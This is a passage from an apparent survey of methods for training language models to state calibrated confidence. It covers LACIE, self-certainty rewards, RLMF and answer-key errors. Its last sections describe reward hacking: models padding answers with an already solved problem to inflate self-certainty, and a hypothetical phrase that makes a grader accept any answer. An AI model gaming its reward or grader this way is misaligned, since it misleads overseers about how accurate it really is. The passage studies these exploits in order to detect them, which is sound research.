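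Text can be vague when no question requires specific details. Band and colleagues attribute part of the higher accuracy in the biographies to claims that are less precise but still correct. For example, a paragraph about the racing engineer Rory Byrne includes the claim that he had a profound impact on Formula 1 cars, which is true but of little use.

### Paying for correct acceptance

LACIE uses a simpler choice, which is whether to accept an answer. For each of 10,000 trivia questions, Mistral-7B wrote ten responses of a sentence or two. Another copy of the model acted as the listener. It was told to pretend it knew nothing about the world and given the rule "If the answer sounds confident, you should accept it." A program hid the answer within each response, so the listener had to judge by the rest of the wording. The listener produced a probability of accepting each response, and anything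 above the median of 0.66 counted as acceptance.

Training used only an order of preference among the four possible results. The points in the last column come from the instructions for a later study with people.

| Answer | Listener | Rank in training | Kinds of pair won and lost | Points in the human study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts | Joint best | 2 won, 0 lost | +1 |
| Wrong | Rejects | Joint best | 2 won, 0 lost | +1 |
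| Right | Rejects | Second worst | 1 won, 2 lost | −0.5 |
| Wrong | Accepts | Worst | 0 won, 3 lost | −1 |

This order allows five kinds of pair in which one answer ranks above the other. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues collected 2,757 pairs of each kind and trained the speaker on them with direct preference optimization (DPO).

These payoffs make sense for a listener, who can't change the answer. But a speaker earns as much for a wrong answer that the listener rejects as for a right one that the listener accepts, and the wrong answer is much easier to produce. The reader's forecast avoids this weakness. One kind of pair even ranks a hedged wrong answer above a hedged right one. This breaks Tan and colleagues' condition for a safe reward, which is that a right answer given with minimal confidence earns at least as much as a wrong one.

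The exploit didn't become common. Of the questions Mistral-7B answered, it got 59 percent right before training and 60 percent right after. A likely reason is that DPO trained on a fixed set of sincere attempts, so it had no deliberately wrong answers to reinforce. An algorithm that samples new answers throughout training would have more chances to find the exploit.

The model started to say "I don't know", although every answer in its training data was a specific one. It abstained on 25 percent of questions, up from 1 percent. Before training, it had answered 33 percent of those questions correctly, compared with 62 percent of the others, so it tended to abstain on harder questions but also gave up some right answers.

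With the simulated listener, the area under the curve (AUC) rose from 0.54 to 0.74 for Mistral-7B and from 0.53 to 0.80 for Llama3-70B. AUC here measures how well the listener's probability of accepting an answer separates right answers from wrong ones. DPO on pairs labelled only by correctness reached 0.58 and 0.65, so adding the listener's decisions to the training signal helped a lot.

### Five people in a trivia game

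Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then gave five people answers to 100 trivia questions, presenting the answers as suggestions from a teammate. They excluded cases where a person already knew the answer.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 31 | 30 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 32 | 17 |
| Right answers rejected | 6 | 7 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 10 | 24 |
| Total points | 6 | 33.5 |

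The share of wrong answers that people accepted fell from 76 to 41 percent, while they accepted almost as many right ones. That is a large effect for a model that learned from a simulated listener, though five people are too few to show how much readers vary. The points also didn't affect anyone's pay. Accepting an answer is worthwhile under the point system when it has more than a 57 percent chance of being right, but the instructions were to reject answers with less than a 50 percent chance.

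### The source of the label

DPO usually trains models on human preferences, and it uses the same Bradley–Terry formula as the reward models in RLHF. In LACIE's training, the answer key and the listener's decision determined the winner of each pair, rather than which answer someone liked better. If people had picked their favourites from the same answers, the same algorithm would have learned their taste for confident wording instead. Preference feedback and decision feedback therefore differ in how the labels are produced, and either kind of label can be used with DPO, PPO or GRPO.

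LACIE's labels depend partly on a model's judgment of whether an answer sounds confident enough to accept. Turning the results into pairs also discards the size of each gain or loss, although the mix of pairs restores some of that information. A wrong answer that the listener accepts loses in three kinds of pair, while a right answer that the listener rejects loses in two and wins in one.

### A confidence for every sentence

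Later work on long answers has partly moved away from readers. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, trained models to add a confidence from 0 to 10 after each sentence, which a program can read without interpreting the text. A fact-checking model compares each sentence with Wikipedia or search results and gives it a factuality score f between 0 and 1. With the stated confidence rescaled to q, the main part of the reward is the average over all sentences of

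f ln q + (1 − f) ln(1 − q)

This is the logarithmic score, extended to sentences that are partly true. The published code then rescales it and raises the result to the power 1.5, which makes the score slightly improper. If a sentence has a 70 percent chance of being entirely true and is otherwise entirely false, the best report is about 0.72 instead of 0.70, a difference that has no effect on a scale of whole numbers.

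Zhang and colleagues used this reward with GRPO and also tried DPO. In each DPO pair, both texts have the same sentences, but the preferred text has the fact-checker's scores and the rejected text has random wrong scores. As in LACIE, the pairs are based on factual correctness. The table shows Llama-3-8B's calibration error on text it wrote itself, measured with a version of ECE for graded labels. LUQ, the comparison method, samples several texts and measures how much they agree.

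| Method | Topics from real chats | Biographies | PopQA (varied topics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUQ | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| GRPO | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| DPO | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

Both methods used only the first kind of topic for training, so the improvement carried over to the other two. In a test with Gemma-2-9B, the approach was about 20 times faster than LUQ. On two of the three tests, DPO no longer outperformed GRPO when both models rated sentences from a fixed text.

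Tan and colleagues point out that accuracy is secondary in this kind of training. A model could earn a high reward by writing only obvious facts with full confidence, and no reader's question would lower its reward for leaving out the interesting ones. To check for tricks like this, Zhang and colleagues compared length, factual accuracy and variety of wording before and after training and found little change. Writing only obvious facts would probably have raised factual accuracy, so this is fairly good evidence that the model didn't do that.

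Two people also checked GPT-4o's fact-checking on 312 sentences, and their average scores had a rank correlation of 0.88 with GPT-4o's. That supports the labels, but it doesn't test whether people would sensibly use a "6" after a sentence.

### When people read differently from the simulation

A model trained with a simulated reader learns the wording that leads that reader to good forecasts or decisions. Suppose the simulated reader takes "likely" to mean 75 percent, the value on the list that Claude used to grade the biographies. The model then learns to write "likely" for claims that are right three times out of four. Someone who takes the word to mean 60 percent will be underconfident in those claims and won't act on them when a decision requires at least a 70 percent chance.

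Band and colleagues compared people's readings with Claude's. For the fully trained model, people's confidence figures had a correlation of 0.63 with Claude's and 0.89 with each other's, though the second correlation was measured on only about 50 questions. People therefore seem to share a way of reading these paragraphs that differs somewhat from Claude's. Their forecasts were still almost as well calibrated as Claude's on average, perhaps because their figures were sometimes higher than Claude's and sometimes lower.

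The study may overstate how well this works for ordinary readers. The researchers told participants to take the text literally, and showed them the correct answer while they judged how confident the text should make them. They also dropped five of the fifteen participants, and removed their labels, after those participants' agreement with Claude fell sharply. Carelessness may well explain the fall, but the rule would also exclude careful people who interpret hedges in their own way. The trained model used many percentages, which leave less room for interpretation than words do.

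LACIE has less protection against the problem because it deliberately rewards tone. When asked when the attack on Pearl Harbor took place, the trained model gave the right month, a confidence of 100 percent and the rationale "Pearl Harbor. Duh." The listener is instructed to accept confident answers, so it has no reason to reject this one for its tone. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues acknowledge that people might find such a teammate annoying. The automated tests also used the same listener as the training, so they would count wording that works only on that listener as a success. The study with five people is the only check against this.

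Developers could reduce the mismatch by collecting people's forecasts on the trained model's texts and retraining the simulated reader on those forecasts. Band and colleagues suggest studying how different groups of users interpret words such as "likely", so that a model can adapt its wording to each group.

A simulated reader that interpreted words exactly as people do would still lack their prior knowledge. Both papers tried to exclude readers' own knowledge, but a doctor reading a model's note has usually examined the patient. Suppose two illnesses are equally common, the examination makes one of them 60 percent likely, and the note gives the same figure. If the note relies on separate evidence, such as a blood test, the doctor should be 69 percent sure, because each source gives odds of 1.5 to 1 and these multiply to 2.25 to 1. If the note relies on the same examination, the right figure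 is still 60 percent. The doctor therefore needs to know what evidence the note is based on, but a reward from a reader without prior knowledge gives the model no incentive to include that information.

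## How confidence scores are gamed and what they measure on unfamiliar questions

The rewards described so far mostly rely on something outside the model, such as an answer key, a judge, a fact-checker or a later event. These cost money, and for many questions none is available. Several groups have therefore tried rewarding a model for its own confidence, without checking whether it is right. The idea has some merit because models are often more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, so rewarding confident answers might also favor right ones.

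### Confidence as the only reward

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, call their method Intuitor. It uses GRPO but replaces the correctness reward with *self-certainty*, which measures how far the model is from giving every possible next token the same probability. If there are V possible tokens and token j has probability pⱼ, the self-certainty at one position is

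−(1/V) Σ ln(V × pⱼ)

The reward is self-certainty averaged over all positions in the response. Suppose there are only four possible tokens. Self-certainty is 0 if each has a probability of 0.25, 0.43 if one has 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, and 2.08 if one has 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. It doesn't matter which token has the 0.97, so a wrong digit written with near certainty gets the same reward as the right digit would.

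Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 maths problems without using the answers. The table compares this method with rewarding correct answers and with rewarding agreement with the model's own most frequent answer. GSM8K and MATH500 test maths, LiveCodeBench tests writing programs, and CRUXEval tests predicting what a given program will output.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
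|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Correctness | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Agreement with most frequent answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

On maths, rewarding self-certainty produced most of the improvement that a correctness reward did, without any answer key. Its lead on LiveCodeBench disappeared when the researchers removed the penalty for drifting away from the starting model. With the larger Qwen2.5-7B, the correctness reward was slightly ahead on LiveCodeBench, at 20.0 percent against 19.0 percent.

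In *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (RLSF), van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025) measure confidence only in the final answer. A frozen copy of the model writes ten solutions to each question, each starting with a different one of the ten most likely first tokens. At each token of the final answer, they subtract the second-highest token probability from the highest, then average these gaps. If the model gives "42" a probability of 0.9 and "41" a probability of 0.05, the confidence is 0.85. They rank the ten solutions by confidence and run RLHF with PPO, using this ranking in place of human preferences.

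| Model and test | Accuracy, before → after | ECE, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 53.7% → 58.6% | 0.429 → 0.419 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MultiArith | 79.4% → 78.1% | 0.208 → 0.184 |
| Gemma 2 2B, GSM8K | 85.6% → 88.1% | 0.122 → 0.125 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MultiArith | 98.1% → 98.8% | 0.074 → 0.078 |

RLSF's results are more mixed than Van Niekerk and colleagues claim. They say it improves calibration on every task without harming accuracy, but the expected calibration error (ECE) rose slightly for Gemma and accuracy fell on one test for Qwen. Before RLSF training, the models already reached 58.5 and 89.2 percent on GSM8K when they wrote ten solutions and kept the most confident one. The gains there came mostly from learning to give that answer at the first attempt.

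### Ten rollouts that agree on a wrong answer

A confidence reward can reinforce a wrong answer. Suppose a model is asked when the Suez Canal opened, and six of ten rollouts answer 1859, three give the correct year, 1869, and one answers 1867. Each rollout gets a reward of 1 if it agrees with the most frequent answer and 0 otherwise. The group's mean reward is 0.6 and its standard deviation is 0.49, so GRPO gives each 1859 rollout a score of +0.82 and each of the others −1.22. Training makes 1859 more likely until all ten rollouts give it.

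| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts that answer 1859 | 6 | 10 |
| Rollouts that answer 1869 (correct) | 3 | 0 |
| Average reward | 0.6 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 30% | 0% |

The reward has reached its maximum, and the model is always wrong. Switching to a correctness reward now wouldn't help, because there would be no correct rollout to reinforce. Before training, that reward would have given each of the three correct rollouts a score of +1.53.

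If the most frequent answer had been 1869, the same process would have raised accuracy to 100 percent. Whether a confidence reward helps therefore depends on how often the model's most frequent answer is right. Suppose a model gives its most frequent answer 70 percent of the time on every question. That answer is right on 60 questions out of 100, and on the other 40 the model gives the right answer 20 percent of the time. Average accuracy is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 50 percent. If training makes the model always give its most frequent answer, accuracy rises to 60 percent, but confidence in that answer rises from 70 to 100 percent. The model's overconfidence, the gap between that confidence and how often the answer is right, therefore grows from 10 to 40 points. Accuracy can't rise any further unless the model's most frequent answers change.

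Self-certainty pushes a model in the same direction as a vote among answers, though it is not exactly a vote. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) compares it with two rewards based on entropy, which measures how spread out the model's probabilities are. None of the three formulas includes the correct answer. For one of the entropy-based rewards, the expected reward is the negative of the model's average entropy, so the model can raise it only by becoming more certain. The paper proves, for an idealized model, that rewarding self-certainty or using the other entropy-based reward also reduces entropy.

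### What happens when training continues

Zhang and colleagues trained several models with these rewards and measured accuracy every 20 steps. The table shows accuracy on MATH500. "Token entropy" is the reward for low average entropy.

| Model and reward | Start | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 60 | Step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, self-certainty | 52.4% | 58.3% | 52.6% | 49.6% | 45.4% |
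| Qwen3-1.7B, self-certainty | 58.7% | 62.1% | 57.1% | 56.3% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, self-certainty | 59.1% | 57.1% | 52.2% | 51.8% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, token entropy | 59.1% | 72.2% | 72.3% | 79.8% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math, self-certainty | 53.2% | 63.0% | 64.6% | 65.6% | 67.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, self-certainty | 63.6% | 62.1% | 59.1% | 53.4% | 49.6% |

For Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy was highest at step 20 and below its starting level by step 60. With the two entropy rewards, the same model's training collapsed by step 20 or 40. The model already specialized in maths, however, kept improving, probably because its most probable answers were more often right. Qwen3-4B with token entropy also gained 20 points on MATH500. Its accuracy on the harder AIME problems rose from 50 to 62 percent at step 20, then fell to 31 percent by step 80, though the AIME test is so small that one problem counts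 for nearly 4 points.

Much of the early gain had little to do with maths. Qwen2.5-3B originally solved 291 of the roughly 500 problems, but in 31 of these cases it didn't put the answer in the required format, so the grader gave it no credit. By step 20 it solved 289 and made only one such formatting error. By step 40 the formatting errors had gone, but it solved only 261. (Zhang and colleagues give the last total as 235, which is evidently the number of wrong answers, since their own breakdown adds up to 261.)

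One of their examples shows how extra certainty can hurt. The task is to find the remainder when a long polynomial is divided by x² − 1, and the correct answer is −13x + 3. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B found this answer but kept rechecking it until it ran out of space. At step 40 of training with token entropy, it found the answer and stopped. At step 80, it added up the terms in x incorrectly, wrote −5x + 3, and stopped without checking. In most of their runs, words that often introduce a check, such as "wait", "but" and "alternatively", became less frequent during training.

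The last row of the table suggests that models already fine-tuned to follow instructions have less to gain. Zhang and colleagues blended the weights of an ordinary model and an instruction-tuned one in different proportions, and found that blends with low initial entropy barely improved. This isn't a firm rule, because Zhao and colleagues got a modest gain from an instruction-tuned Llama model, from 43.6 to 47.6 percent on maths.

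The two groups disagree more sharply about Qwen2.5-3B. Zhao and colleagues also trained it with self-certainty, on the same kind of problems and with a similar batch size, and saw no collapse over two passes through the data. Their settings may explain this, since their original settings made larger models collapse immediately, and they had to simplify the prompt, lower the learning rate and sample more responses. But their results are also consistent with an early peak, because the model scored 61.8 percent on maths after only ten steps and 61.2 percent at the end.

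Confidence may be useful as a short warm-up before training on correctness. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model on self-certainty for one pass and then on correctness for another, it scored 67.2 percent on MATH500, compared with 64.4 percent after two passes on correctness. Averaging the two signals in a single run did no better than correctness alone.

### Stated confidence that matches the model's own consistency

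*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) makes different use of metacognition, the model's judgment of its own thinking. Its method, RLMF, mainly aims for *faithful* calibration, where the confidence a model states matches how consistently it gives the same answer. RLMF also rewards correct answers and factual calibration, so it has an outside check.

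The model writes a confidence after each sentence. The trainer samples more responses, measures how consistently they support the sentence, and counts the stated confidence as faithful if it is close to that figure. Let F be the share of faithful sentences in a response. The trainer also asks the model to predict F, and calculates

Z = 1 − (predicted F − actual F)²

If a response is more faithful than average, training multiplies the faithfulness part of its score by 1 + Z, where Z is larger when the model's prediction is closer to F, the fraction of sentences that are faithful. For example, if four of five sentences are faithful, F is 0.8. If the faithfulness part of the score starts at 0.10, a prediction of 0.8 raises it to 0.20, while a prediction of 0 raises it only to about 0.14. The training algorithm is GRPO without the division that makes forecasters overconfident.

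Liu and colleagues trained on 2,000 factual questions from PopQA and tested on ten datasets. Their faithfulness score runs from 0 to 1. The Brier penalty compares the model's consistency, not its stated confidence, with whether its answers were right.

| Model | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, same rewards without Z | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
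| Llama-3.1-8B, RLMF | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B, same rewards without Z | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B, RLMF | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |
| GPT-5 | 0.61 | 69% | 0.19 |

The paper's headline gain of "up to 63%" is in Qwen's faithfulness, which rose from 0.51 to 0.83, not in its accuracy. Most of the gain came from datasets other than PopQA. Without Z, Qwen scored 0.75 on PopQA but 0.20 on a hallucination test, so predicting its own faithfulness seems to have helped the model apply what it learned to new kinds of questions.

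Faithfulness is useful for judging how settled a model's answer is, but not how likely the answer is to be right. In the Suez example, a model that answers 1859 with 100 percent confidence after training would be perfectly faithful. Llama's stated confidence also followed its consistency closely after RLMF, but that consistency had a Brier penalty of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for a constant 50 percent.

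### Accuracy on familiar questions, consistency elsewhere

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, found that checking every answer during training prevents this confusion of consistency with accuracy, but only on questions close to the training data.

Researchers trained ten open models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters, to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test questions came from topics left out of training. To produce the confidence scores, the researchers trained a probe, a small layer that reads the model's internal activations, together with part of the model. They used supervised learning, not reinforcement learning, but trained with squared error, which favors honest predictions just as the Brier score does.

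For each question, Yax and colleagues read the probability of every option. Accuracy is the probability of the right option. Consistency is

1 − H / ln M

where H is the entropy of the probabilities and M is the number of options. It is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. The table shows three cases with four options.

| Model's probabilities | Accuracy | Consistency |
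|---|---|---|
| 0.25 for every option | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.97 for the right option, 0.01 for each other | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 0.97 for one wrong option, 0.01 for each other | 0.01 | 0.88 |

The last two rows have the same consistency, but their accuracy differs by 96 points. Confidence scores would differ between these rows if they tracked accuracy, but not if they tracked consistency.

Before training, the correlation between the models' written confidence and their accuracy was only 0.04. After training, confidence scores from a probe had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy on test questions. Part of that gain may come from using a probe instead of written numbers.

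On arithmetic questions, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence correlated more strongly with its accuracy (0.99) than with its consistency (0.84). On medical questions, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. On these questions, the model was often confident when it almost always chose the same wrong option, and it never predicted an accuracy below 25 percent, the accuracy expected from guessing.

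The likely reason is distance from the training data. The arithmetic test questions resemble the arithmetic training questions, while ophthalmology, for example, has little in common with other medical topics. To test this explanation, Yax and colleagues evaluated every model on every dataset. The table gives the correlation of confidence with accuracy minus its correlation with consistency, so a positive number means confidence followed accuracy more closely than it followed consistency.

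| Training questions | Test questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +0.23 |
| Arithmetic | Science or medicine | −0.14 |
| Science or medicine | All datasets | −0.13 |

The pattern also held for individual questions. Across 38,581 test questions, the further a question was from the nearest training questions, the more closely the model's confidence matched its consistency rather than its accuracy. The correlation with distance was 0.49, so distance leaves much of the variation unexplained.

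Yax and colleagues compare the two signals to first-person and third-person knowledge. A model can detect how concentrated its own answers are on any question, and the models learned to use this early in training. The second signal, that the model usually gets a certain kind of problem wrong, is more like a teacher's knowledge of a pupil and requires examples of that kind of problem. If a model learned a false belief from its training text as firmly as a true one, both may produce the same internal signal, and confidence training on other subjects gives it no way to distinguish them.

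The study covers only short factual questions answered without written reasoning, so RLCR's written analyses might detect some errors that this probe misses. Still, the study offers one explanation for why RLCR was much better calibrated on its training domain than elsewhere. Molas's objection to Jev was about differences between two customers' data. The study adds that on a new kind of question, the confidence score may measure something other than accuracy. A developer who wants confidence to reflect accuracy in ophthalmology therefore needs to include ophthalmology questions in training.

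### Errors that repeated sampling can't reveal

Asking the same model several times won't expose an error it makes every time. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models 100 trivia questions and sampled three more answers to each. One model got nine questions wrong, and on four of those all three extra answers agreed with the wrong answer. The other model got eight wrong, and the same thing happened on two of them.

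The models' written confidence separated right from wrong answers better than agreement among the samples did, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.96 and 0.94, compared with 0.77 and 0.79. So written confidence can contain more information than a few repeated answers do. But these figures are imprecise because there were so few errors, and trivia is one of the most familiar kinds of question for a language model.

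Comparing the confidence of different models may not help a program much either when it has to choose which model should answer a question. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 leading models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks. Confidence was related to performance overall, but the relationship collapsed once they removed the questions on which all the models agreed. The models seem to recognize which questions are easy or hard in general, but not which ones they themselves will get wrong. Maths appeared to be an exception because reasoning models were solving the problems before stating their confidence.

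The usefulness of confidence scores varies greatly between models on a more unusual task, judging who wrote a text. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models judged authors' ages. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o were more confident when they were wrong than when they were right. DeepSeek V4 stated about 88 percent confidence almost every time, so its scores were of little use for telling which answers were right.

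*Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested models on naming the author of a text. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 gave a wrong name with at least 80 percent confidence in only 0.3 and 0.4 percent of their answers, and they were underconfident overall. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash made such errors in 5.1 percent of its answers, and its average confidence was 43 percent although it was right only 5 percent of the time. Poor calibration on unusual questions is therefore not inevitable, though these tests can't show which training method made the difference.

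### Errors in the answer key

A reward based on outcomes avoids some of these problems, but it teaches the model to predict what the answer key will say. Suppose an answer has a chance p of being right, and the key or grader gives the wrong verdict on a random share e of answers. The answer gets credit if it is right and the verdict is correct, or if it is wrong and the verdict is incorrect. The chance of credit is

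p′ = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

Under a proper score, the best report is p′ instead of p. If p = 0.95 and e = 0.1, then p′ = 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86, so the model does best by stating 86 percent confidence in answers that are right 95 percent of the time.

| True chance of being right | Best report when 10% of verdicts are wrong |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 0.95 | 0.86 |
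| 1.00 | 0.90 |

Errors in the answer key pull every reported confidence toward one half. A test that uses the same flawed key won't reveal the problem, because a model that states 86 percent will be marked right 86 percent of the time and have an ECE of zero, while a model that correctly states 95 percent will look overconfident by nine points.

The logarithmic score penalizes that correct confidence especially heavily. Suppose the model's answers are always right and it states 99.9 percent confidence. If one verdict in ten is wrong, its average Brier penalty is 0.100, compared with 0.090 if it had stated 90 percent. Its average logarithmic penalty is 0.69, compared with 0.33. Occasional wrong verdicts can therefore dominate training with the logarithmic score, even when the model's confidence was justified.

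If e is known and the errors really are random, a developer can recover the true chance from

p = (p′ − e) / (1 − 2e)

which turns 0.86 back into 0.95. To estimate e, someone has to recheck a sample of the verdicts. It is tempting to recheck only the answers marked wrong, but that sample would give a misleading estimate. In the example, 9.5 percent of all answers are right but marked wrong, and 4.5 percent are wrong and marked wrong. About two thirds of the apparent errors are therefore mistakes in the grading, even though only a tenth of all verdicts are incorrect. This problem grows as models become more accurate. Meyer and colleagues had to correct errors in their trivia benchmark before they could measure how well confidence predicted correctness.

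Real graders rarely err equally in both directions. If exact matching rejects 10 percent of right answers because of their wording and accepts no wrong ones, the best confidence to report for an answer with probability p of being right is 0.9p, which is too low at every level of confidence. If a lenient language model grader accepts 10 percent of wrong answers and rejects no right ones, the best report is p + 0.1(1 − p), which is too high. For an answer with a 50 percent chance of being right, the best report would then be 55 percent.

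Errors in the answer key do more damage when they follow a pattern, because the model can learn the pattern. If the key consistently lists 1859 instead of 1869 as the year the Suez Canal opened, the model gets the highest score by answering 1859 with full confidence. The score is still proper, but it rewards the model for honestly predicting the key's answer, even when that answer is wrong.

### Graders that a model learns to exploit

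A grader with a systematic weakness is more dangerous than an answer key with random errors. Random errors don't depend on what the model does, but training reinforces outputs that score well, which may include outputs that exploit the grader's weakness.

Zhao and colleagues saw this happen when they measured self-certainty with a fixed copy of the original model instead of the current one. Around step 100, the model in training began adding a second, already solved problem to the end of its answers. Its responses suddenly became much longer and its accuracy collapsed.

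The trick works because self-certainty is an average over the whole response. Suppose 200 tokens of difficult reasoning have an average self-certainty of 1, and the model adds 200 tokens of easy text with an average of 3. The overall average doubles to 2, although the answer to the original question hasn't changed.

This exploit didn't appear in the same experiment when the researchers measured self-certainty with the current model, but using the current model doesn't prevent every exploit. With the original settings, Qwen2.5-7B already tended to go on to an unrelated problem after solving the one it was given, and training with the current model's self-certainty made this more common. Rewarding low entropy, a related measure, led the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B to repeat a single character whatever the prompt.

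A Brier term wouldn't prevent this kind of exploit if the correctness grader had a similar weakness. Suppose a model is right 60 percent of the time and can't tell which answers are right. Under RLCR, its best average reward is 0.6² = 0.36. If it finds a phrase that makes the grader accept any answer, it can add the phrase, state 100 percent confidence, and get the full reward of 1. The model would then appear perfectly accurate and calibrated in the training records. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the collapse was visible because they also measured accuracy on separate problems with known answers. A developer who relies on an automatic grader needs a similar test that isn't used in the reward, and needs to check especially for wrong answers given with high confidence.
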